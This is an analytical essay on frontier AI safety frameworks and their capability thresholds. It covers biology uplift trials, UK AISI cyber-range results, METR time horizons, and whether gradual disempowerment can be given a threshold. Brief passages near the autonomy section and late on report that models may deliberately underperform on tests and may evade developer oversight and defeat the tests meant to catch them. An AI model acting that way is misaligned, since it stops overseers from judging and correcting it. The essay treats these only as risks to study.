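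So the entry lost its structural part and kept the part that resembles a capability. The drafters didn't say they narrowed it to make it measurable, and their reading of the Act could also explain the change. Still, the change resembles what happened in Karnofsky's proposals, where the need for a test affected how he described persuasion more clearly than it affected whether he considered it.

Even the narrower entry, harmful manipulation, has been hard to put into practice. When the code's signatories met in March 2026, eight months after its publication, they were still working out risk scenarios for it. This is an early step under the code, which has a company write these scenarios before it tests the model or decides whether the risk is acceptable. In July, the Commission's AI Office discussed with the signatories how information about the real-world use of models could support risk assessment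 and supplement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

OpenAI has had the same difficulty with manipulation. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to satisfy EU law, estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three specified risks but doesn't yet do so for this one. The code lets a company express its estimate as a label such as "moderate" and rely partly on expert interviews and past incidents, so OpenAI's difficulty suggests that the problem is not just a shortage of exact numbers.

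OpenAI may be right to suspect that watching for influence operations after release works better than evaluating models beforehand, but the code also requires companies to do these evaluations and set measurable tiers. For CBRN and cyber offence, it is hard to tell whether the drafters chose the risks because they suited tiers or listed them first and then required tiers. For manipulation, the drafters clearly required tiers before companies knew how to set them.

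## How well weapons, cyber and autonomy risks can be measured

The measurability explanation assumes that companies can measure the listed risks fairly well, with manipulation as an exception. Checking this requires distinguishing test scores, real-world abilities and expected harm. A score might be the share of virology questions a model answers correctly. Developers treat the score as a sign of a real-world ability, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work, and treat that ability as a sign of expected harm, which is the severity of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A score can accurately reflect an ability even when nobody knows how much harm to expect from that ability.

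### Biological weapons

Most biology benchmarks are exams. A developer can run one on every new model, but an exam can't show whether the model's answers would help anyone. Uplift trials come closer to measuring this by comparing people who have a model with people who have only ordinary tools.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study done entirely on computers. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program in Python, did longer coding tasks, usually one each. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices with language models were much more accurate than novices without them. The study shows that models help beginners do better on biology tests, but it did not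 test whether they help with laboratory work, such as keeping a cell culture alive.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did test that kind of skill, in the largest and longest randomised trial of its type. Novices worked in a physical laboratory, and the main measure, chosen in advance, was how many completed a sequence of tasks modelled on reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from a copy of its genetic material. Those with access to language models were no more likely to complete the sequence than those without.

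Very few people in either group finished the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose that 100 people had a model and 100 didn't, and that ten of the first group finished but only five of the second. The model would seem to have doubled the success rate, yet a gap that large would appear fairly often even if the model made no difference. The researchers also found signs of a smaller benefit, with people who had models finding it easier to start tasks and getting further through the protocols. These findings were exploratory and are less reliable than the main comparison, because researchers can look at many such outcomes and some will favour the model by chance.

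Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The researchers suggest that people learn some laboratory skills better from a demonstration than from text, such as keeping samples free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If so, exam scores exaggerate how much a model helps an untrained person. But the participants may also have used the models badly, and the researchers recommend giving participants more training in future trials. A determined attacker would have months to learn how to get good advice from a model.

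Anthropic had to decide before it had evidence of this kind. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any earlier Anthropic model, including tighter security for the model's weights and extra measures to stop it from helping with CBRN weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, as it had for earlier models, but it had not established that the threshold had been crossed. In Anthropic's own trial, people who used the model wrote better plans for obtaining a biological weapon than people who had only the internet.

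The laboratory trial, which used models from about the same time, gives some reason to think that better plans would not have led to many more finished weapons. That doesn't make Anthropic's decision a mistake, because the trial couldn't exclude a modest benefit and a single success could be catastrophic. The decision shows that a threshold can lead to action without an accurate measurement. Anthropic needed tests good enough to reassure it about weaker models, and it acted when the results were no longer reassuring.

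The laboratory trial also shows that the most informative test for biology is so slow that it mostly measures models people have already replaced. Its results came out in February 2026, and developers have since released much more capable models.

Even a perfect uplift trial would leave the expected harm very uncertain. Suppose ten people a year try to cause an epidemic, each success would kill 100,000 people, and a model doubles each person's chance of success. If that chance was 1 in 10,000 before, the model adds 100 expected deaths a year. If it was 1 in a million, the model adds one. The trial could produce the same result in both cases, because it measures only how much the model improves people's chances. There have been too few biological attacks to estimate the original chance of success from experience.

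### Cyber offence

Cyber tests can be much more realistic, because researchers can build a working network and let a model attack it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, calls these networks cyber ranges. On 1 December 2026, it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

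Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI left none this time and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

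AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, which covers models that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. These tests come very close to measuring the ability that the threshold describes, much closer than a virology exam comes to measuring the ability to make a virus.

The conditions of the test still leave a good deal open. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what members of the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several other limits that the institute acknowledged:

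- The network had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding to them.
- It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search through.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though they had no login details.

The test had no security team, which matters most for judging real attacks. It can't show whether the Astra models could go unnoticed for 15 hours on a monitored network, keep their access once someone noticed them, or cause lasting damage. AISI found a similar problem when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year. It noted that its ranges didn't penalize a model for actions that would set off security alerts. Meta's tests for a "high" cyber rating, by contrast, look for attacks that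 trigger no alerts, so the same performance could meet OpenAI's highest threshold without proving that a model meets Meta's lower one.

The models may also be more capable than the test could reveal. Thesis9 reports that AISI considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Once two models succeed every time, the success rate can't distinguish them, and only time and cost can show which is better. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range and expected it to remain difficult for longer.

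The gap between the two models was smaller in a test on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how well the model found and exploited flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra, which always broke into Zero Energy, solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never broke in, had still solved between 14% and 17% in each of the three lower groups. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that the people who graded the challenges couldn't predict very well which ones would be hard for a model.

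Any fixed test soon becomes a poor guide because models keep improving. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the new projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

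The expected harm from cyberattacks is easier to estimate than the harm from biological weapons, though still difficult. Criminals often attack companies, and insurers and governments can count at least some of the losses. If a model reduced the cost of a break-in to $168, analysts could look for an increase in attacks and compare the damage with earlier years. But most past attacks were far from catastrophic, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. Damage might therefore rise much less than attackers' ability, or it might rise more if hospitals and power companies are slow to repair their systems.

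### Autonomy and AI research

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human expert. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then has each model try the same tasks several times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

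The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b·log₂(h/t)))

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of eight hours and b equal to 1, the predicted success rate is 73% on four-hour tasks, 50% on eight-hour tasks and 27% on 16-hour tasks. The horizon is not the time for which a model can work alone, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

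Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

According to the same report, these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that METR had been running out of hard enough tasks. In March 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test set had few very long tasks and that METR had often had to guess how long people would take to do them. By May, METR was calling any measurement above 16 hours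 unreliable. Harder tasks solve this for a while, but someone has to design them and pay experts to spend days on each one.

Outside checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The stable trend is useful for forecasting progress, but less so for a company with a capability threshold, which depends on the level a model has reached. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to a little over four months of progress, so a company using a time horizon as its threshold could apply its safeguards that much too early or too late.

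Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not be equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Progressing from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

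Long horizons on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary research. The tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can mostly be scored automatically. The human times come from contractors who are new to the problem, so they are closer to a new employee's times than to those of someone who knows the project well. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from other test scores, which may explain some of the gap, but a gap this large is hard to explain by estimation alone.

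Some of METR's newer tasks require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so a model could be excellent at coding and still speed up a laboratory by less than one would expect from its time horizon.

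OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is based on how much a model helps the company's researchers overall. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A time horizon of 27 hours can't be converted into this measure. A mid-career engineer knows a project's history, notices when an experiment isn't worth running and asks colleagues for help, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model overnight. To apply the threshold, OpenAI has to judge how much slower its researchers would be without the model, which it can't observe directly once they all use it.

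METR ran into this problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to internal evidence, and Newsroom America describes the finding as a possible doubling of the pace. That is close to the point at which Anthropic's threshold for automated research would apply, so the exact answer matters. But much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check how close the company is to its threshold.

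Knowing the exact speed of research wouldn't be enough to predict how much harm to expect. Faster research might produce dangerous models before good safeguards exist, but it might also produce the safeguards sooner. The harm from loss of control depends on what a model would do as well as on what it can do. Models may also deliberately underperform in tests, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a machine that can't recognise a test.

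### What companies do when the tests can't decide

Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 partly because of such problems. In earlier versions, it promised to hold back any model that crossed a threshold until the matching safeguards were ready. It no longer makes that a general promise, and it moved some of the strictest protections into its recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing regular risk reports, in which it uses all the available evidence to assess how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work.

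One reason was competition from less careful developers. The other was that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory research hadn't settled the question. Anthropic could add safeguards as a precaution, as it had in May 2025, but it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act while it was uncertain itself.

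Karnofsky's if-then bargain depends on both sides recognising when a condition has been met. In biology, the two sides could reasonably disagree for a long time about whether Anthropic's models had met one, which is a serious problem for the bargain.

Most frameworks don't specify how much risk is too much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the maximum risk it will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of a harm. The frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that someone else could check.

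The overall scores were low too, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be natural for such a young field. Their standard, which comes from an earlier proposal led by study co-author Siméon Campos, is also demanding. They scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. Several companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have revised their frameworks since the study.

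Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion would score 75% on governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies can borrow rules about committees and audits from older industries, but no older industry has needed a way to turn a model's test scores into a probability of disaster.

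The study also found that most companies scored near zero on plans to look for risks nobody had identified. Their frameworks and tests concentrate on categories chosen in advance. A company that tests only for weapons, cyber offence and autonomy will keep improving its measures of those risks, but is unlikely to discover that it could have measured other risks too.

### Ranking the listed risks

The evidence supports a rough order, from the risk whose tests track harm most closely to the one whose tests track it least.

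| Risk | From score to real-world ability | From ability to expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Close for breaking into networks, but largely untested against active defenders | Uncertain, though past attacks provide some data |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Close for knowledge, weak for laboratory work | Very uncertain, with few past attacks to learn from |
| Automated AI research | Close for checkable software tasks, weak for judgement and overall research speed | Almost unknown |
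| Loss of control | Weak, because it depends on what a model would do outside the test | Almost unknown |

Cyber offence ranks first for measurability with some confidence, because its tests resemble the harmful act and people can compare forecasts with real attacks. The order of biology and AI research is less certain. METR's tests of software skill are better than any quick test of laboratory help, but in biology people at least agree on the event to prevent and understand its consequences fairly well. Chemical weapons share a row with biological ones because companies usually group them, although the trials described here concern biology. Nuclear weapons have no row because secrecy keeps most developers from testing properly for nuclear risks.

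Measurability therefore varies widely within the standard list, and the differences don't match how firmly companies list each risk. Cyber offence has the best tests, yet Anthropic leaves it out of its thresholds. That omission alone is weak evidence, but loss of control has the poorest tests of the four risks, and Meta still added it in 2026.

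## The case that structural risks cannot be given thresholds in principle

Meta listed loss of control even though the tests for it are poor, so a structural risk might not need an excellent test to be listed. But it would need some test, and several arguments suggest that nobody could ever build one. Gradual disempowerment is a good case for examining these arguments because researchers have described it in unusual detail and, if they are right, few risks are graver.

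### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought to run, which protects people even when nobody is steering. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

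In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. A café depends on customers who have money, and most of them earn it by working. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved on to other tasks, but AI could take over those too. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster competitors, and students would have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI was about to master. As people earned less from work, they would have less power to decide what the economy produces.

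A less obvious safeguard in culture is that harmful ideas have always depended on people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and eventually read much of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading no matter what it did to people.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computers reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. Procedure required Petrov to alert the leadership, but he correctly judged the report a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite warning. A government that automated its army would lose officers like Petrov and have less to fear from troops who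 sided with the public.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not keep each other in check. The state can protect workers and public opinion can restrain companies, but companies can also influence both. For decades, tobacco companies used their wealth to shape government policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on the government's payments while the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

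The outcome could be relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich or get richer but make a smaller share of decisions. It could also be absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen without anyone intending it, even if every AI system involved did exactly what its user asked.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes plenty of feedback that worsens disempowerment and almost none that slows it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The European Union may also absorb the shock better than the United States because it protects workers more strongly. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global and permanent.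 Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect that AI-equipped security forces could suppress it and that countries that held back would fall behind. History supports Jedlička more on whether people will resist than on whether they will succeed, since smashing looms did not stop their spread. Gradual disempowerment could be unlikely and still justify a threshold, as long as it is plausible enough that people would want a warning.

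### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The decisive route is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI destroying humanity in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a trigger causes a collapse. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, fake news has destroyed public trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and markets are unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, and governments are too weak and divided to organise a response.

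A cyber threshold might help to prevent that attack, but society would remain just as fragile and exposed to the next trigger. Gradual disempowerment, the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, is the harder case for thresholds because it needs no trigger. People could permanently lose their influence without a blackout, a war or any other event that a company lists today.

Six arguments based on this picture conclude that thresholds won't work, but they don't all rule out the same thing. Some count only against capability thresholds. They leave room for society-level thresholds, which create a duty to act when some quantity describing a society, market or institution reaches a preset value. Others count against any threshold but not against measurement, as when people can follow a trend exactly and still have no good reason to draw a line at any point along it. An argument against measurement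 itself would rule out the most, because a threshold needs something to measure.

### The risk belongs to a society, not a model

Two societies could use the same model and get very different results, depending on who owned it, which decisions they handed over to it and what the law allowed. So no level of capability marks the point where disempowerment begins.

Research on groups of AI agents supports the premise that tests of one model can miss what happens when many interact. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives collusion and cascading failures as examples, and *Institutional AI* (2026) warns that a system can become unsafe even if every component follows the rules. Suppose a thousand companies use AI purchasing agents that buy early whenever they expect a shortage. Together, the agents could cause a shortage, even though each would pass any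 test run on it alone.

This argument counts only against capability thresholds, and one reply is that weapons risk also depends on society. A model that helps people make pathogens is less dangerous where hospitals detect outbreaks early. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) includes stronger social defences, such as using AI to repair flaws in critical infrastructure quickly, among the ways to reduce misuse. Developers still set capability thresholds for weapons because they treat capability as a proxy for risk.

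The reply shows that a threshold doesn't have to capture everything that matters. But capability is probably a worse proxy for structural risk than for misuse risk. If a model gets better at helping novices make pathogens, the danger from those novices rises unless defences improve as well. With accounting, even the direction of the effect depends on the society, because a better model might give accountants shorter hours in one country and leave them with no income in another.

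A simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (2026) suggests that a gradual social process could still have a capability threshold. It models how people's own competence changes as AI improves, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Human competence stayed above 0.80 while AI capability was below 0.80, then fell to 0.59 when AI capability reached 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. The simulation assumed that AI could do about 70% of professional thinking tasks and that people felt moderate pressure to copy others who used it. Competence would presumably drop at a different point in a society with different habits. The simulation also measures competence rather than influence, and it can show only that such a threshold is possible. The argument therefore still holds in a modest form, because a capability threshold for gradual disempowerment would work only together with assumptions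 about the society using the AI.

### Many developers and users cause it together

Shah and colleagues of Google DeepMind define structural risks as harms that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls. A threshold in a company's framework sets out what one developer should do about its own models. If the definition fits gradual disempowerment, no such threshold can prevent it. Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of their plan for similar reasons, saying they are much harder for a developer to address and often require new norms or institutions.

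*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes selection pressures, network effects and other causes that operate largely regardless of what each participant wants. An employer who values human staff may still have to replace them if customers prefer a cheaper, automated rival.

Defining structural risks as those no single company can control doesn't show that gradual disempowerment is one of them. If two or three developers supplied most of the world's AI, one of them might be able to prevent much of the harm. Even if no developer could do so alone, the argument would count only against thresholds that place the whole duty on one company.

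Climate change has the same structure. In the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), the philosopher Luke Elson points out that neither one drive in a gas-guzzling car nor a small rise in one country's aviation taxes makes a meaningful difference to the climate. Much of the world has still agreed on a limit to warming. Governments could likewise agree on a society-level threshold for AI and divide up the duties that follow from it.

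Countries would be tempted to leave the work of limiting AI to others. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries which gave up the economic benefits of AI could become less powerful than those that did not, so limits on AI would need international cooperation. That cooperation may be very hard to achieve, but the difficulty is in getting people to act on a threshold, not in setting one.

### Small steps leave no natural line

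Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (2012, originally 1990) describes a person attached to a device that passes an electric current through the body. The dial has 1,001 settings, and the difference between adjacent settings is too small to feel. In Elson's version, the person receives £10,000 each week for turning the dial up by one, and can never turn it back down. Each turn seems worth the money, but someone who keeps accepting ends up in agony.

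People might lose their influence over society in much the same way. Each time an office hands a task to AI, it saves money, and the loss of human influence is too small to notice. Any threshold has to fall between two of these steps. If a threshold is justified only when there is an important difference between the steps on either side, then no threshold is justified. That requirement would rule out thresholds for any gradual process, whether in models or in societies, but it wouldn't rule out measurement, since anyone can still read the number on the dial.

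The weak premise is that a threshold needs an important difference between the cases just on either side of it. Elson, like Quinn, thinks the rational response is to consider the whole sequence, choose a reasonable stopping point and stick to it. Elson would take £50,000 in exchange for an occasional ache, and accepts that £40,000 or £60,000 would also be reasonable. The exact stopping point is arbitrary within a range, but never stopping is clearly a mistake.

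Law often draws lines across gradual change, but *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) shows that it can do so badly. Kolber imagines a hundred women lined up by height and asks where the tall ones begin. Nobody can answer sensibly without knowing the purpose, such as reaching a shelf or playing professional basketball. Jurors face a similar problem when they decide whether a reckless killing was bad enough to count as murder, usually without knowing what sentence would follow. A threshold for disempowerment would also need a purpose, such as acting while voters could still reverse the change at an ordinary election. That purpose wouldn't determine an exact number, but it would rule out many bad ones.

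Kolber also recommends letting legal consequences grow gradually where possible, so that a small error in placing a line has only a small effect. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a tax that could work this way, taking a larger share as revenue from AI grows. It would require measurement but no single threshold.

Structural risks may also have a natural threshold. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, give a common definition of a tipping point as a state in which a small change in conditions can greatly change a system. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to look for such points in human influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes one, a "reversibility threshold" beyond which ordinary institutions could no longer rebuild the human skills they had lost. The threshold would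 depend on how fast AI improved and how much institutions had already delegated to it, so a limit that was safe one year might not be safe the next.

Tipping points in society are harder to establish than this suggests. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) notes criticism that researchers use the term too liberally. It also describes poverty traps, which are much easier to fall into than to escape. If disempowerment works like that, people would have to act well before the damage became obvious. They would also have to consider several systems together. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) reports that climate tipping points that interact pose a substantially greater risk than separate studies of each would suggest. A limit based on wages alone could be too lax if falling wages also weakened voters' influence over the state.

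Thresholds can also shift gradually after people set them. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes how judges tend to defer to a colleague whose decision departs only slightly from earlier cases. Over many cases, these small departures can add up to a large change in the law that no one approved as a whole. This is a good reason to make a threshold hard to revise, but it doesn't justify having no threshold.

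### No outside reference point shows how well a society serves its people

A Cold War treaty banned one Soviet missile but permitted another that looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, which gave readings that didn't depend on what either government believed or wanted. Kulveit and colleagues concede that for many of the systems they discuss, people "lack external reference points" for judging how well those systems serve human interests.

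The most radical of the six arguments is that nobody can measure how well a society serves its people, so no threshold can be based on it. Measuring it would mean comparing what people get with what they want, but the society also shapes what they want. People who grew up with AI companions and AI-written news might report great satisfaction, and no outside standard would show whether society was serving them well or had taught them to want whatever it supplied.

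One reply is to use people's earlier goals as the standard. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does this for a single person who takes advice from an AI. In simplified notation, its index is

D(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

where V(alone) is how well the person could have done without the AI, and E[V(t)] is how well they can expect to do at time t after dealing with it. Both use the goals the person had at the start. Someone who could have reached 70 alone and can now expect only 50 has an index of 20, even if they have come to think that 50 is fine.

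This works less well for a whole society, which has no single set of original goals. Holding the original goals fixed also means counting some welcome changes of mind as losses. By the prevailing standards of 1900, for example, equal rights for women might have looked like a failure. The index also does not yet cover the case that causes trouble here, in which the AI changes what the person wants.

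A better reply is that a warning doesn't require a measure of how well society serves people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose their protection when institutions stop needing them, and that need is easier to observe. For instance, researchers can calculate the share of government revenue that comes from wage taxes without deciding what people ought to want. This share is only a proxy, since a government might keep serving people it didn't need, but capability tests are also only proxies for the danger of an attack.

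So the argument doesn't show that the causes of disempowerment in the economy and the state are impossible to measure. It is still strong for culture, where part of the harm may be a change in what people want.

### People disagree about which influence matters

Suppose two neighbours live in a country where AI does most of the work. Both live comfortably on payments from the state and vote in elections that change very little. One feels freer than any of her ancestors, while the other feels like a dependant whose comfort lasts only as long as the government chooses. They agree on all the facts, but anyone who sets a threshold for disempowerment has to side with one of them, and further evidence won't show which of them is right. So it seems that no threshold can be objective.

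*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course. People could be disempowered in this sense while alive and prosperous. The definition also requires that people have lost any realistic way to regain their influence, so handing decisions to AI is not enough by itself. The two neighbours could both accept this definition and still disagree about which influence is meaningful.

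This argument counts against any threshold presented as neutral, but not against measurement. Researchers could measure how freely people live and how easily they could change their government, and publish the results separately.

Thresholds for the listed risks aren't neutral either. OpenAI sets a much lower threshold for severe harm in its document for regulators than in its main framework, and no test could have shown which was right. A threshold needs a clear rule. People who disagree about when adulthood begins can still agree on whether someone has turned 18. Raman and colleagues recommend making thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed them.

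Agreement may also be easier in a narrow area. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that rival countries could each insist that the other keep humans in control of its weapons, because both would fear fully autonomous weapons more than human-controlled ones. The countries wouldn't need a shared theory of human influence.

The disagreement makes it important who sets the threshold. A company that sells AI to replace workers has an interest in a narrow definition of disempowerment. An elected legislature has a much better claim to set the threshold, as long as it still represents the voters.

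### The institutions that would respond may weaken first

A threshold works only if someone measures honestly and someone acts on the result. Gradual disempowerment could weaken the institutions responsible for both. AI companies would gain influence over a state's regulators as the state came to rely on them for revenue, and officials might depend on those companies' models to analyse the statistics. A threshold could therefore fail when people most needed it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process may undermine society's usual ways of correcting course.

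*Policy myopia* adds that a formal right to object could make things worse. If AI systems reviewed the objections and rejected almost all of them, officials could still use the procedure to help justify delegating more.

A related problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that an indicator tends to become unreliable once people have a reason to influence it. Suppose a law required action if humans made fewer than half of a country's decisions about welfare benefits. An agency could have an official approve each AI recommendation with one click. The recorded share of human decisions would stay at 100%, even if nobody read the recommendations.

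Indicators can be misleading even when nobody manipulates them. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone relying on a wage threshold would be reassured by rising wages during the years when it was easiest to act.

This argument applies to any threshold, and it could eventually apply to measurement too, because a captured government might stop publishing accurate statistics. But it doesn't show that a threshold adopted today would fail, because if institutions weaken gradually, they still work for a time.

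Models and companies can also distort the results of weapons tests, and developers have responded with outside testers and safety margins instead of giving up on thresholds. For structural risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. Because countries differ, as Jedlička points out, researchers in a country with healthy institutions could also report on one where institutions had decayed. That protection would weaken if competition pushed every country in the same direction.

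The comparison with weapons is limited because, in gradual disempowerment, the harm and the loss of the ability to respond are partly the same process. A model that gets better at virology doesn't make a public health agency less willing to respond to an outbreak. Loss of control is a closer parallel, because a model that evades its developer's oversight may also defeat the tests meant to catch it. Meta lists that risk anyway, so this kind of difficulty doesn't necessarily make a threshold pointless, but people would need to act on early and incomplete evidence.

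### The claim that survives

None of these arguments shows that structural risks can't have thresholds. Shared causes make it harder to assign duties, gradual change leaves some choice about where to set the threshold, and disagreement about values makes it important who sets it. Lawmakers face all of these problems when they write ordinary laws.

The argument still supports a narrower claim. No level of model capability marks the start of gradual disempowerment in every society, so a useful threshold would have to include some measure of the society itself. That measure would usually track how much institutions still need people, because there is no agreed way to measure how well institutions serve people. The threshold would also have to trigger action early enough for governments to carry it out. The claim that measurement is impossible in principle is strongest for culture, if AI gradually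 changes what people want.

If this is right, a framework made up only of capability thresholds will miss gradual disempowerment however good its tests become. That partly supports the measurability explanation, because the developers' choice of what to measure would exclude the risk. But the risk would be excluded because the framework measures only models, which doesn't prove that the risk can't be measured.

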